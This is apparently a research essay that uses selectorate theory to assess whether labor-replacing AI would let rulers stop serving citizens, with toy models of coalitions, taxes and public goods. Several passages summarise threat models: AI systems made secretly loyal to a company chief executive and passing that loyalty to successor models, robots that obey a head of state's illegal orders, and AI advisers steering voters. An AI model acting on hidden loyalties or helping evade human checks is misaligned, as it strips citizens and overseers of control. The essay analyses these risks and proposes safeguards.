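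Elsewhere in the series they are more careful. They give three reasons why states have come to treat people better over the past few centuries: Enlightenment ideas, greater wealth and technology, and the incentives that states face. AI would remove the incentives, but it would also add to wealth and affect ideas in complicated ways. They also accept that cultures and institutions change slowly. So their argument requires only that incentives outweigh the other influences in the long run, which is a weaker claim than that rulers serve people *only* out of need.

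One of their historical examples comes from *Anarchy as Architect*, a 2024 article by MacInnes and colleagues. Bronze weapons were very effective, but bronze was scarce, so a small elite of charioteers could dominate the battlefield and hold power. Ironworking later made it possible to arm a large part of the population. Massed infantry replaced the charioteers, power became less concentrated, and economic inequality fell.

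The example suggests that rulers have to share with the people who are useful in war. But much of the pressure in it comes from other states, since a kingdom that stuck to chariots would lose to one that armed its farmers, while in selectorate theory the pressure comes from a challenger at home. The two kinds of pressure could lead to opposite forecasts. Drago and Laine argue that a country that taxed its AI companies to pay everyone a basic income could fall behind its rivals, so even a kind ruler might not dare. A challenger who needed millions of votes might win them by promising that income.

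Kulveit and colleagues make the milder claim that most, but not all, of a state's good behavior comes from people's implicit influence, which they have because the state can't function without them. People also influence the state explicitly, for example by voting. Kulveit and colleagues add that the implicit influence is hard to appreciate because nobody has ever seen a state without it. This also weakens their argument, since nobody can say how badly such a state would behave. Rentier states come closest, but even they need people to staff the police and the army.

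Hadshar describes the economic incentive as an addition to democratic governments' duty to represent citizens. Losing it would remove a self-interested reason to govern well, but other reasons would remain. She doesn't say how much effect they would have.

Carvalho spends more time on whether moral commitment could prevent this outcome, and doubts that it could. A feudal lord stood far above his peasants, but he lived among them. He had a steward, a clerk, a butcher and a blacksmith, and traditional obligations tied him to them. A family whose robots grew its food and cleaned its house would have no such ties, and he expects it to feel less shared identity with everyone else over time. This is speculation about how rich people would come to feel, but it at least addresses an objection that the blunt version of the premise ignores.

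Forethought's report doesn't depend on the first premise. It is about who could seize power, and the danger it describes would exist even if most rulers were kind.

The texts broadly agree on the second premise, that rulers need people for money and for getting things done. Kulveit and colleagues give the most detail on the army and police, which restrain a government in two ways. A government can't treat them too badly, or harm too much of the population they come from, because they could overthrow it or stand aside while someone else did. Individual soldiers and officers can also refuse particular orders.

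A garrison that stands aside is letting the ruler fall, not leaving undone a job that a robot could do instead. The votes and threats of revolt that Drago and Laine mention similarly give people power over a ruler who may have no use for their work. The texts list these powers together with taxes and labor, and then tend to treat AI as a substitute for all of them. Some give separate reasons why revolt would become harder, mainly surveillance and armed drones, but they explain less about why votes would stop counting.

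### What AI would take over

The third premise has a part about money and a part about obedience, and the texts disagree about the money.

Drago and Laine expect states to rely on taxes from AI companies and from the firms that use their products. They suggest watching for a large rise in corporate taxes' share of government revenue as a sign that the curse is taking hold. In 2022, that share averaged 11.5 percent across the countries of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Kulveit and colleagues also assume that AI would generate much of the tax revenue as it took over work and innovation.

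Carvalho thinks the state could end up short of money. He imagines a family that owns a car factory. Today it sells the cars and uses the profit to buy food and clothes and to pay cooks and gardeners, and the government collects tax at several points. If the family converts the factory to make robots for its own use, and the robots grow its food and cotton on its own land, it no longer buys or sells anything the government could tax. Other countries would also have trouble taxing American AI companies, which could shift their profits to tax havens. Taxes on spending wouldn't help much if most people had no income to spend.

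The disagreement matters because the leader in selectorate theory pays her supporters out of the state's revenue. If Drago and Laine are right, she would have plenty of revenue and could do without taxpaying workers. If Carvalho's family is typical, she might have very little, and the people with the robots would be the ones with something to offer. Carvalho also describes a case in between, in which the government makes a deal to tax the AI companies, which gain a large say in how it spends the money.

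The part about obedience requires machines that are capable and would also obey illegal orders, because even cheap robot soldiers would be no use to someone planning a coup if they refused. Forethought assumes AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons development and cyberattack, along with robots that can fully replace soldiers and manual workers. It quotes a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run, which could fall below $1 with mass production.

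Forethought doesn't expect AI systems to be slavishly loyal to leaders by default, because there will be pressure to make them follow the law, especially in armies and governments. But it worries that leaders will push for loyalty to themselves and that some will succeed. In one of the report's scenarios, an army facing a rival power buys robots in a hurry. The head of state, as commander-in-chief, wants the robots to obey him. The developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state, without making clear which comes first, and in some situations the robots carry out illegal orders.

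This point about loyalty matters for selectorate theory, although Forethought doesn't connect the two. In the model, a leader has to pay a colonel enough that no challenger can outbid her. A challenger couldn't bribe a robot built to obey one person, so the leader would only have to pay for its upkeep.

A ruler who replaced ten thousand soldiers with machines would still have to trust whoever built them, and might come to depend on a few people at the company that supplied them. Forethought also describes how the chief executive of an AI company could have its systems made secretly loyal to him. Those systems would then help design the next generation with the same loyalty, and so on until some of them controlled weapons.

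Drago and Laine write that AI and robotics will replace the need for humans across the economy, the military and the bureaucracy. Kulveit and colleagues make the weaker claim that AI has the potential to replace people in many of a state's functions.

### Who would be left to satisfy

In selectorate theory, the fourth premise would be a fall in W. The texts describe several changes, and not all of them are falls in W.

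Forethought comes closest to selectorate theory. It argues that a coup leader might need some human help at first, but could afterward replace everyone with loyal AI, "including their closest allies". Strikes and civil disobedience would achieve little, because AI could do the strikers' work. The ruler would then have almost nobody to satisfy. Forethought also explains in more detail than the others how a country could reach this point, through a coup or through a head of state who gradually fills the government with loyal AI systems.

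Drago and Laine are less certain. They present their claim about the keys to power only as a possibility, and they don't know whether AI armies would make coups easier or harder overall. Fewer people would have to go along with an army's actions, which should make a coup easier, but software could also control an AI army more tightly than custom and training control a human one, which might make a coup harder.

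In Hadshar's account, AI companies replace citizens as those a government has to please. She illustrates the wider danger with an invented company, Apex AI. In 2029 the US government puts all advanced AI development under a council of officials and executives, and Apex gets three of the nine seats. By 2032, AI companies generate most federal tax revenue. The president proposes to block a merger between Apex and a competitor, but the proposal fails after the council's economic models, which run on Apex's systems, predict that blocking the merger would wreck the economy and let China get ahead.

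The winning coalition may not have shrunk in this story. The country still has a president, and nothing suggests that voters have lost the power to choose one. But when they ask their personal AI advisers about the merger, they are talking mostly to models from the two merging companies, which persuade them that it serves the national interest. This looks more like the possibility Ravid raised in his overview, that a leader can gain from keeping her supporters badly informed, than a fall in W. Hadshar gives another reason why elections might matter less even if they continued. If AI made events move very fast, a vote every few years would come too late to affect most decisions.

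Kulveit and colleagues describe a scenario in which the ruler loses power too. Politicians come to rely on AI for advice about which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law means. Eventually neither voters nor the politicians they elect have much influence over important decisions. Nobody has to plan this, because at each step the AI does the job better. Selectorate theory can't describe such a country, because in the theory a leader always makes the decisions and wants to keep her job.

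### What people would lose

Drago and Laine argue that states will have an incentive to slash public spending, because educating people would no longer bring in revenue. They use schools to answer the common objection that people will always want humans for some jobs. Most parents might well prefer a human teacher, but that wouldn't give the state a reason to pay for one. This answer works if revenue was the state's only reason for funding schools, but a government that needed the parents' votes would still have another.

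They are much less definite about what will happen. They deny that the outcome is inevitable and think strong democratic institutions could prevent it, as in Norway, which spends its oil money on its people. Their account of existing rentier states also became slightly milder. Drago wrote in January that these states leave all but a few people in abject poverty "in most cases", but the April version says "in many cases".

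They are more pessimistic about autocracies. They accept that a serious threat of revolt has led some autocrats to build welfare states, but they don't expect this to help much in the future, since a ruler who gives in can return to repression later. AI surveillance would also let the state spot nearly all major threats early, and cheap autonomous drones could defeat an armed uprising. They conclude that democracy is probably necessary for avoiding the curse. Their prediction therefore depends a good deal on the kind of government a country has when the technology arrives.

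Carvalho describes the worst outcome, in which elites would have no reason to pay for a universal basic income and might undo public education, health care, pensions and unemployment insurance. Some things that the state now provides for everyone, including scientific research, could become "club goods" that small groups produce for themselves. In selectorate theory's terms, these public goods would become something like private goods. At the extreme, a tiny elite lives in palaces served by robots, and everyone else is gone. Carvalho presents this whole sequence as a tail risk, unlikely but bad enough to be worth preparing for.

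Forethought warns that a ruler who had replaced everyone with AI could commit atrocities and might stay in power indefinitely. It says little about public spending.

Kulveit and colleagues separate public services from rights, which the fifth premise treats as one. In the milder of their two scenarios, a state run largely by AI might have less crime, less petty corruption and better public services than states have today. Its citizens would still have lost most of their influence over it, and it would lose less by rolling back their civil liberties. Generous payments wouldn't solve this problem and could make it worse, because people who once supported the state through their taxes would depend on it for their income, giving it economic leverage over them.

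## Needed as a supporter or needed as a worker

A ruler may need people's support, because she would lose office without it, or their work, because the harvest or the border patrols depend on it. Selectorate theory is about the need for support. Many writers on AI risk start from the need for work and draw conclusions about support, usually without explaining the step between.

A ruler can need people as workers without needing them as supporters at all. *Political Competition and Economic Growth* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2001) uses the English succession of 1199 as an example of a tiny selectorate. When Richard I died, 197 barons and the pope chose among three candidates. England's peasants grew the barons' food but had no part in the decision.

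A place in the winning coalition doesn't depend on what a supporter does for a living either. In the same article, Bill Clinton's coalition in 1992 was the 43 percent of voters who chose him, or perhaps only as many of them as he needed to beat George Bush's 38 percent. A surgeon's vote added no more to it than the vote of someone who had never held a job.

The mathematics is just as indifferent to work. In their 2008 article, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith write down the condition a leader must meet to keep her supporters. In slightly rearranged form, it is:

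v(g) + u(z) + [δ/(1 − δ)] · (1 − W/S) · u(z) ≥ v(ĝ) + u(ẑ)

The right side is the value to a supporter of the challenger's best offer this round, with ĝ for public goods and ẑ for private goods. The left side starts with the value of the leader's own offer, g and z, and ends with her advantage, which depends on how much people care about later rounds (δ) and on the chance that a defector ends up outside the challenger's lasting coalition (1 − W/S). A supporter's job does not appear on either side. Labor matters in the budget, because the output of all residents raises tax revenue, but a supporter's output counts the same as anyone else's.

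### The missing premise

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper on the problems that very fast AI progress could bring, briefly makes the argument from work. It says that dictators have needed a coalition of supporters to "administer the state and prevent popular uprisings", and that they would stop needing one if AI that followed their commands could do those things. The supporters here are people with tasks to perform, like the soldiers, officials and workers in the Forethought report, although the argument sounds like selectorate theory.

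Applied to one person, the reasoning goes:

1. AI can do this person's job.
2. So the ruler no longer needs this person's work.
3. So the ruler no longer needs this person's support.

The last step doesn't follow unless the person's power to help remove the ruler comes from doing the job, which is true of only some people.

Borretti comes closest to defending it. He asks why voters in modern democracies have a say when hardly any of them threaten violence, and concludes that a group has power if its members can coordinate and either have weapons or can withhold their work. On this view, votes count because voters could stop working.

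Borretti acknowledges that most people in rich countries work in services, and that many of them could strike for months without anyone going hungry. But he argues that the roughly one-fifth of the French economy outside services can still paralyze the country, so office workers are in effect free-riding on truck drivers and dock workers.

Borretti's reply turns the premise into a claim about whole populations. Someone with a useless job, or none, can have political power as long as enough other people do vital work. Borretti admits that he doesn't much like this reply because it is hard to falsify. Democracies would look healthy until machines took over the last of the material work, so no one could find out before then whether he was right.

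### Five people a ruler might need

A retired voter is the simplest counterexample to the individual version of the premise. She does no paid work, yet democratic governments spend heavily on people like her. According to the OECD, its member countries spent an average of about 7.7 percent of GDP on public pensions in 2019, and Italy spent about 16 percent. Social Security, the US public pension and disability program, cost about $1.5 trillion in 2024, more than a fifth of all federal spending. Retired people also vote. The US Census Bureau put turnout in the 2020 presidential election at 76 percent for people aged 65 to 74 and 51 percent for those aged 18 to 24.

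Votes probably explain only part of pension spending, since autocracies pay pensions too. Workers accept pension contributions partly because they expect a pension themselves, so a government that abandoned its retirees would soon have trouble with people who still had jobs. But it is very hard to explain pension spending by how useful the recipients are.

Borretti thinks the most likely reason his prediction might fail is that institutions simply carry on. He points out that retired baby boomers have no jobs and are still the most powerful group in every Western country. He explains this by saying that "the people with the jobs and the guns" don't want chaos. If so, retirees' power depends on those people, and once machines did all the jobs, it would depend only on the people with guns.

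A foreign oil engineer in Qatar is in the opposite position. Foreigners make up nearly nine-tenths of the country's population and an even larger share of its workforce, and the country would stop functioning if they all went home. In the model, they are among the N residents but outside the selectorate. An engineer may earn an excellent salary because other countries would also hire him. That salary is not a private good in the theory's sense, because it pays for his work and not for his loyalty to the emir. If AI could run the gas fields, he would lose his income, but the emir would need as many supporters as before.

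A citizen with the same job has more influence, though a strike can fail even when the work is vital. Venezuela's oil workers and managers walked out in December 2002 to force President Hugo Chávez from office. Oil production collapsed, but the army stayed loyal to Chávez, and he remained in office and dismissed about 18,000 of the strikers. Iran's oil workers struck against the shah in late 1978, and the monarchy fell the following February, after the army declared itself neutral. Two cases can't settle much, but in both the outcome depended a good deal on what the army did.

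Most governments need the work of tax officials, but an official can rarely bring down a government by refusing to do it. The ruler can appoint someone else, and most people will keep paying in the short run. Kulveit and colleagues note that tax collection relies on widespread voluntary compliance rather than constant coercion.

The official may be a supporter for some other reason, though. Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues mention Boss Tweed's New York and Mayor Daley's Chicago, where politicians depended on patronage and on local leaders who could deliver blocs of votes. In such cities, a public job is partly a reward for political support. Software could process the tax returns, but the mayor would still owe something to whoever had delivered the clerk's vote. This suggests a rough test for any post. If a ruler automates it and still has to find the official another reward, the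 official was needed as a supporter and not only as a worker.

A ruler normally needs a general both as a supporter and as a worker, but AI could remove either need without removing the other. If software plans campaigns better than the general does but the troops still follow his orders, he is as dangerous to the ruler as before. He stops being a threat if drones that obey only the ruler replace his troops, even if he is still the better planner and just as useful. Someone who asks only whether AI can do the general's job will misjudge, in both cases, whether the ruler still needs his support.

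Finally, a conscript is easy to replace, and no autocrat would bother to buy his individual support. But his work is the one kind that can end a regime almost overnight if enough people stop doing it. In March 1917, soldiers in the Petrograd garrison were ordered to put down demonstrations. They had never had a say in who should be tsar, but when they mutinied and joined the demonstrators, Nicholas II abdicated within the week.

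### Soldiers who can refuse

The argument from work is strongest for conscripts. A conscript can help remove a ruler because he carries her weapons. If a machine carries them instead, he loses both his job and that power, so the missing premise is true of him.

The basic selectorate game cannot represent this, because its players only choose between two politicians and nobody can disobey an order. Later versions come closer. *Institutional Change as a Response to Unrealized Threats* (Bueno de Mesquita and Smith 2022) describes what a leader's backers can do when the public is about to rise up. They can support the uprising and hope to keep their privileges, launch their own coup, or defend the leader. They will take risks for her only while they expect her to last, since a leader about to fall cannot offer future rewards.

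*Political Life Cycles* (Melnick, Smith and Bueno de Mesquita, 2026) models this choice as a game. The leader sets her policies and the public decides whether to rebel. Her coalition then learns how badly she is doing on everything other than its rewards. If the public rebels, the coalition can suppress the revolt and keep her, suppress it and replace her, or let it win. Suppression lowers coalition members' payoffs by h if they keep the leader and by half as much if they replace her, because a revolt is much weaker once its target is gone.

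This gives the public some power. Suppose, for example, that h is 8 and that the leader's present and future rewards are worth 10 more to a supporter than what he would get under a successor from inside the regime. In quiet times, supporters tolerate any failure of hers that costs them less than 10. During a revolt, keeping her also costs them 4 more than dropping her, so they tolerate only failures that cost them less than 6. People who rebel may therefore bring about her removal even if they have no hope of defeating the regime.

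If machines do the suppressing, h falls to zero and the limit is 10 with or without a revolt. Unless the supporters would prefer the revolutionaries to a new leader of their own, rebelling achieves nothing, and people who understand this will stay at home. In the model of Melnick and colleagues, the leader also discourages revolt by providing more public goods than the cheapest way of pleasing her coalition would require. When h is zero, she stops providing this extra amount too.

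Cheap suppression takes power from the public but not from the leader's coalition, whose members can still depose her for the usual reasons and whom she still has to pay. Her supporters lose their power too only if the machines obey her and nobody else, so that they can neither withhold the machines during a revolt nor use them in a coup. Writers who say that AI would replace soldiers often treat these two losses of power as a single change. An army of robots under twenty colonels, each with his own codes, would weaken the public but leave the leader dependent on the colonels.

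Rulers have tried to get around refusal before. *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman*, a forum post on military technology and forms of government, mentions the old practice of recruiting police from a different ethnic group than the people they control, so that some resentment exists from the start. Its author expects autonomous weapons to allow the same thing on a large scale, with enforcers who are also hard to bribe. This seems right but incomplete. Forethought calls people's reluctance to follow unethical or illegal orders a crucial check on power throughout history, and even guards with no ties to the population can still refuse because they are frightened, unpaid or ashamed.

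How much of this counts as a fall in W depends on the regime. The argument applies most directly to military juntas, whose selectorate consists of officers, and to personal dictatorships that rest on a guard force. Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues identify the winning coalition in Leopold's Congo with the Force Publique, the small force that ran his system of extraction. Machines that took orders only from Leopold could have replaced that coalition entirely. In Saddam Hussein's Iraq, they identify the coalition with the Republican Guard and Saddam's own clan, so automating the Guard would have removed much of it.

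One-party states are a less clear case. A party's leaders can sometimes vote the ruler out, as Nikita Khrushchev's colleagues did in 1964, but those colleagues had the head of the KGB on their side. A ruler with her own machines could ignore such a vote if her authority over them didn't depend on her party post. If it did, the party's leaders might keep their power even without human soldiers to enforce their decisions.

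In a working democracy, soldiers belong to the winning coalition only as voters, so replacing them with robots would not reduce the coalition's size, W. It would, however, remove a safeguard against coups. Forethought argues that mature democracies rarely have coups because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. If a president lost an election and ordered the army to keep her in power, that loyalty could lead soldiers to refuse. Automation would make the order easier to carry out, but someone would still have to give it, and until then a retired voter would count as much as she does now.

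The argument also depends on machines being able to hold a country down, which several commenters on *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman* disputed. One maintained that no number of robots could protect mines and factories from a truly hostile population unless the ruler was willing to kill or expel everyone nearby, so the ruler would still need people to accept her rule. Another replied that this willingness was the real point of disagreement. I think the exchange mixes up obstruction and support. People who can sabotage a mine may force a ruler to make concessions without having any say in who holds office, so losing one's place in the coalition doesn't mean losing all power.

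Some of Forethought's proposals would keep humans in the chain of command. One would have only human soldiers respond to a domestic revolt. Another would put each small group of autonomous weapons under a different junior officer, so a commander could use a large force only by going through officers who might refuse. Those officers would do little of the fighting, but the ruler would still need their support.

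### Replaced by a person or by a machine

In selectorate theory, supporters stay loyal largely because other people could replace them. The leader has to reward a human replacement too, and the coalition stays the same size.

Nobody has to reward a machine for its support, and it isn't a candidate for anyone's next coalition, so it adds nothing to the selectorate (S). If it takes over a post whose holder could help remove the ruler, the winning coalition (W) shrinks by one. If holding that post also made people eligible for the coalition, as military rank does in a junta, S shrinks as well.

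The earlier toy example shows how much this matters. Revenue is again 1,000, and all later rounds together count as much as the present one. The ruler starts with 100 officers in the selectorate and needs the support of 20 of them.

| Change | W | S | Public goods | Cash per supporter | Leader keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 100 | 20 | 27 | 436 |
| Twice as many people become eligible | 20 | 200 | 20 | 26 | 464 |
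| Machines remove half the coalition places; everyone stays eligible | 10 | 100 | 10 | 52 | 469 |
| Machines remove half the coalition places and half the eligible posts | 10 | 50 | 10 | 55 | 440 |
| Machines remove only the posts of possible replacements | 20 | 40 | 20 | 33 | 327 |
| Only ten specialists remain, and the ruler needs five | 5 | 10 | 5 | 133 | 332 |

When more people compete for places in the coalition, the leader can pay each supporter slightly less. Removing places forces the leader to pay each remaining supporter far more, because a challenger can divide the same money among fewer people and the leader has to match the offer. When machines halve both W and S, each remaining supporter's pay doubles and the leader gains almost nothing. The public loses because public goods fall by half.

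Automating the wrong posts can even hurt the ruler. If machines take the jobs of the officers who might have replaced her supporters, those supporters become harder to replace and can demand more. The last row is worse for her than the starting point for the same reason. She needs only five people, perhaps the engineers who maintain the weapons, but only ten are qualified. (The exact amounts depend on the example's functions, and it leaves out any money she saves on wages.)

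A supporter can gain when a machine takes over his work but the ruler still needs his support. Suppose AI doubles the government's revenue to 2,000, while the ruler still needs 20 officers out of 100. The challenger can now offer more, so each officer's pay rises from 27 to 55, even if he has no work left.

Fear of replacement also has different effects when the replacement is a machine. If supporters expect the challenger to automate their posts, defecting becomes less attractive and the leader can pay them less. If they expect the leader to do it, her promise of future rewards is worth less to them. For example, if the 20 officers think they have only an even chance of keeping their places in each later round, she has to pay them about 38 each instead of 27, and keeps 226 instead of 436. A ruler known to be building a robot army may have to pay her human army more until the robots are ready.

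All these figures depend on the machines doing as they're told. Kulveit and colleagues state the same condition when they write that AI systems, "if successfully controlled", don't form independent power bases or challenge authority out of personal conviction. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues instead that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run, because these states rely on loyalty and sacrifice, which machines can only simulate, and because autonomous systems may break the law or undermine the regime. AI would also leave these states with many redundant and disaffected citizens.

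The disaffected citizens are a weaker threat if machines can suppress them without any sacrifice by the coalition. The doubt about control is more serious, because selectorate theory explains loyalty by what a supporter would lose by defecting, and a machine has nothing to lose. Unless the ruler needs no human supporters, she will therefore have to buy the loyalty of anyone who can redirect the machines against her, whatever their job title.

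## Why rulers pay for public goods

Whether a ruler needs people's support or their work also affects what the government buys. A ruler might pay for a school because the parents belong to her winning coalition, or because their children will earn more as adults and pay more tax. Today the two motives usually lead to the same spending, so it hardly matters which one she has. It would matter a lot in a country where machines did the work, because educating children would then do little to raise tax revenue.

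The ruler in the toy example has only the coalition motive. She has 500 supporters and spends half her budget on public goods, even though her revenue doesn't depend on anyone's labor. She would also have a tax motive if public goods raised the income she can tax. Labor-replacing AI removes the tax motive but doesn't change the coalition motive unless the winning coalition (W) also shrinks.

In their 2008 article, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith put both motives into one condition. A politician who wants to make the best offer the budget allows chooses public goods g and private goods z so that:

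v′(g) = [p − N·r·φ′(g)] / W · u′(z)

The left side is what one more unit of public goods is worth to a supporter, and the right side is what that supporter gives up for it in private goods. The other symbols mean the same as in the budget constraint, so N·r·φ′(g) is the extra tax revenue from that unit. The W supporters share the cost that this revenue doesn't cover.

The extra tax revenue that public goods generate therefore offsets part of their price. If machines produced nearly everything, a healthier or better-educated population would add almost nothing to taxable output, so φ′(g) would fall to about zero and the ruler would pay the full price. But W supporters would still share the cost, so each one's share would be small if W were large.

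A ruler with many supporters pays for public goods because the supporters want them. The tax these goods bring in makes them cheaper, but it may not cover their cost. If a unit costs 1 and brings back 0.5 in tax, a ruler who cared only about revenue would never pay for it.

### The toy example with taxes

In the earlier version of the example, a supporter's payoff was z + ln g, revenue was fixed at 1,000, and the best offer had g = W. If each unit of public goods instead brings back half a unit in tax, its net cost falls from 1 to 0.5, and the best offer has g = 2W.

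A ruler who needs 500 supporters (W = 500) does best by offering 1,000 units of public goods and 1 in cash to each supporter. Total revenue is 1,500, of which 500 comes from tax. Suppose AI companies then start paying the government 500, and public goods no longer raise any tax revenue. Total revenue is still 1,500, but public goods fall to 500 and cash rises to 2 per supporter. With W = 10 and total revenue held at 1,010, the same change cuts public goods from 20 to 10 and raises cash from 99 to 100 per supporter.

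The leader still doesn't have to match the best offer in full. With 500 supporters in a selectorate of 1,000, she keeps 167 before the change and 333 after it. Her supporters' payoffs fall only slightly, from 7.57 to 7.55, because the extra cash makes up for almost all of what they lose in public goods. People outside the coalition lose half the public goods and get nothing in return.

In this example, losing the tax motive halves public goods, while shrinking the winning coalition (W) from 500 to 10 cuts them to one-fiftieth, whether or not people still pay tax.

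The sizes of these effects depend on the numbers I assumed. Losing the tax motive would cut public goods by whatever share of their cost they bring back in tax, whether that is a tenth or nine-tenths. That share would have to reach 98 percent before losing the tax motive cut public goods as much as the fall in W does.

A constant return is also unrealistic, because a country's first roads and primary schools may pay for themselves several times over, while later ones bring in much less. Suppose instead that g units of public goods bring in 40√g of tax. Each of the first 400 units then brings in more than it costs, so even a ruler who cared only about revenue would provide 400. A ruler with ten supporters provides 420, and one with 500 supporters provides about 1,190. When AI income replaces the tax, the first ruler provides 10 and the second provides 500.

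This version reverses the comparison for the ruler with ten supporters, because she provided nearly all her public goods to raise revenue. While people still pay tax, reducing W from 500 to 10 cuts public goods by less than two-thirds. If the ruler then loses the tax motive, she cuts the remainder by almost 98 percent.

The logarithm also has the limitation that a richer ruler spends all the extra money on cash payments to supporters. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith use square roots in their numerical examples, so a supporter's payoff is √g + √z, and a richer ruler provides more of both public and private goods. The last version in the table uses these payoffs, and each unit of public goods costs 100 and brings back 50.

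| Version | W | Public goods while people pay tax | Public goods after AI income replaces the tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the cost always comes back | 500 | 1,000 | 500 |
| Half the cost always comes back | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| The return starts high and falls | 500 | 1,190 | 500 |
| The return starts high and falls | 10 | 420 | 10 |
| Square-root payoffs | 500 | 18.2 | 15.9 |
| Square-root payoffs | 10 | 3.3 | 1.1 |

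With square-root payoffs, the ruler with 500 supporters cuts public goods by only an eighth, and 14 percent more revenue would restore them. The ruler with ten supporters cuts them by about two-thirds, and her revenue would have to more than triple to restore them. So whether AI makes a government much richer, or only replaces the taxes it loses, could matter a great deal.

These figures are not estimates for any real country, but in every version, the ruler with ten supporters cuts public goods by at least as large a share as the ruler with 500. This suggests that the loss of the tax motive would be most dangerous in autocracies, and that people in democracies have more to fear from anything that shrinks the coalition. Drago and Laine are also more pessimistic about autocracies, but mainly because they expect AI to make revolt hopeless.

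### Which public goods are most exposed

Drago and Laine list what states tend to provide to make their citizens more productive, including schools, universities, roads, public transport, reliable courts, free speech, support for small businesses, and safety nets that let people take risks. They expect states to lose their reason to pay for these goods, but the tax motive matters more for some of these goods than for others.

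Job training for adults is probably the most exposed, since it exists almost entirely to raise earnings. Much of higher education is similarly exposed. Primary schools are safer where parents vote, because they also look after children during the day and teach things parents value for their own sake.

Voters' wishes could change too. The model treats the value of public goods to a supporter, v(g), as independent of her work, but many people want schools and commuter trains partly because these help them earn a wage. If wages disappeared, a government that needed millions of votes might close training colleges with its voters' approval and spend the money on parks or medical care. That would change which public goods it provided without necessarily reducing the total.

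Care for the very old brings in hardly any tax revenue now, so AI would remove little of the reason to fund it. Funding for this care, like funding for the pensions discussed earlier, depends much more on who votes than on the revenue it brings in.

Rulers would still have a tax motive for some spending, because machines need infrastructure too. Power grids, ports and courts that enforce contracts would help AI companies produce taxable income. Drago and Laine expect states to earn their return by helping AI labs build better models and helping companies use them. Ordinary people would benefit from some of this spending, such as a more reliable grid, but not from a power line that served only a data center.

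A free press and freedom of assembly are also vulnerable because they are coordination goods, meaning public goods that help people organize against a ruler. They help people do business too, since traders need news and workers need to know where the jobs are. Transport can serve both purposes as well. In *Leader Survival, Revolutions and the Nature of Government Finance*, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith give the example of someone who would gladly join a demonstration in the next town but hasn't heard about it and has no way to get there.

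A ruler who depends on taxes loses revenue by imposing censorship, because people who can't communicate or travel freely produce less. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith argue that rulers whose income requires little labor can suppress coordination goods "with little if any damage to their revenue". Income from AI would have the same effect if it didn't depend on what residents knew or where they could go.

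Closing a school only saves the ruler money, while closing a newspaper may also protect her from a revolt. But her supporters lose the newspaper too, and she has to compensate them with private goods, which is cheap for ten people and very expensive for ten million. A large coalition therefore still protects the press after the tax motive has gone. Where the coalition is small, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith expect it often to shrink further after the ruler suppresses coordination goods. Losing the tax motive could therefore indirectly reduce W, but only where W was already small.

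### Does productivity spread power?

In the theory of Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, the size of the coalition determines how many public goods the ruler provides, and these goods then make people more productive.

Grey says in his video *The Rules For Rulers* that the more a nation's wealth comes from productive citizens, "the more the power gets spread out". Drago and Laine similarly argue that citizens gain bargaining power from what they produce as well as from their votes. They say people can remove a government that doesn't meet their needs, because leaders "cannot have an economy or a military without the people".

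Drago and Laine support this with the work of the historian Ian Morris, who argues that new technologies change how societies are organized and what they value. Almost all farming societies became hierarchical and patriarchal. Industrial states did better if they had educated workers, well-off consumers, and scientists and entrepreneurs who were free to work, which on this account is partly why freedom spread.

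Many of the same facts fit either causal direction. Drago and Laine point out that the richest states have the most educated and productive citizens and give them the most freedom. That could be because governments with large coalitions paid for good schools, because educated workers were able to demand a say, or quite possibly both.

The two accounts give different forecasts for a democracy that automates its economy. If people's power comes from their productivity, they lose it when they lose their work, so W falls. If a large W leads to public goods, which in turn make people productive, then automation breaks only the link between public goods and productivity. The government no longer recovers part of the cost of public goods through people's higher output, but it still needs as many votes as before.

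Political scientists have long disagreed about the related question of whether economic development brings democracy. Seymour Martin Lipset argued in 1959 that growth creates a large middle class, which demands more control. According to Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, Adam Przeworski and colleagues later found that income has little effect on whether a country becomes democratic but makes an existing democracy much less likely to collapse. Carles Boix and Susan Stokes, however, found that development does promote democracy.

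The finding about collapse is more relevant to a rich democracy with labor-replacing AI. It is reassuring if wealth itself protects democracy, but less so if the protection comes from how people earned that wealth. Past data can't easily separate the two explanations, since most rich countries became rich through their people's work.

In Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's theory, the source of revenue affects the size of the coalition only under certain conditions. In their 2008 article, they predict that income that needs little labor will make a country less democratic if its coalition is small and it faces a serious threat of revolution. They expect no such effect in a country with a large coalition, or in any country without a revolutionary threat. Their theory therefore gives little support to the claim that voters in an established democracy would lose their power because they had stopped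 paying taxes.

### Rulers who had to ask for money

Grey and the writers on AI risk could find better support in research that explains representative government as a result of rulers' need for taxes. This research is older than selectorate theory and doesn't depend on it.

Bates and Lien (1985), in *A note on taxation, development, and representative government*, modeled bargaining between a government that wants revenue and people who can avoid taxes by moving their assets or using them differently. The government may collect more if it lets these people influence policy in return for their willingness to pay. People with more mobile assets get better terms, so a merchant who can send his money abroad has a stronger position than a farmer who can't move his fields.

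The history of western Europe's parliaments inspired the model, and seventeenth-century England is the usual example. Charles I governed without Parliament from 1629 to 1640 and raised money without its approval. Then he had to recall Parliament to pay for a war against the Scots. Its members couldn't vote him out of office, but they could refuse him money. The quarrel that followed led to civil war and eventually to his execution.

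After the Glorious Revolution of 1688, Parliament gained much firmer control of taxation. North and Weingast (1989) argue in *Constitutions and Commitment* that the winners wanted to protect their wealth from a government that had been able to confiscate it, and that the new institutions let the government credibly promise to respect property. This also helped the government, because people are more willing to lend to a ruler who can't refuse to repay them. England's public debt grew from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697, mostly to pay for war with France.

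*Gradual Disempowerment* draws on the work of Charles Tilly, who compared how European states raised money for war. In the Italian city-states, rulers needed the merchants' money, and councils of merchants took much of the power. Russia had few merchants to bargain with. Its rulers gave landowners power over the peasants, who supplied most of the state's taxes and soldiers and had no say in how it was governed.

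Russia is a serious problem for Grey's version of the claim. Its peasants produced most of the country's wealth for centuries without gaining political power, because serfdom tied them to the land and they could rarely refuse to pay. In Bates and Lien's model, people get influence from their ability to deprive the ruler of revenue, so being productive helps them only if they can do that.

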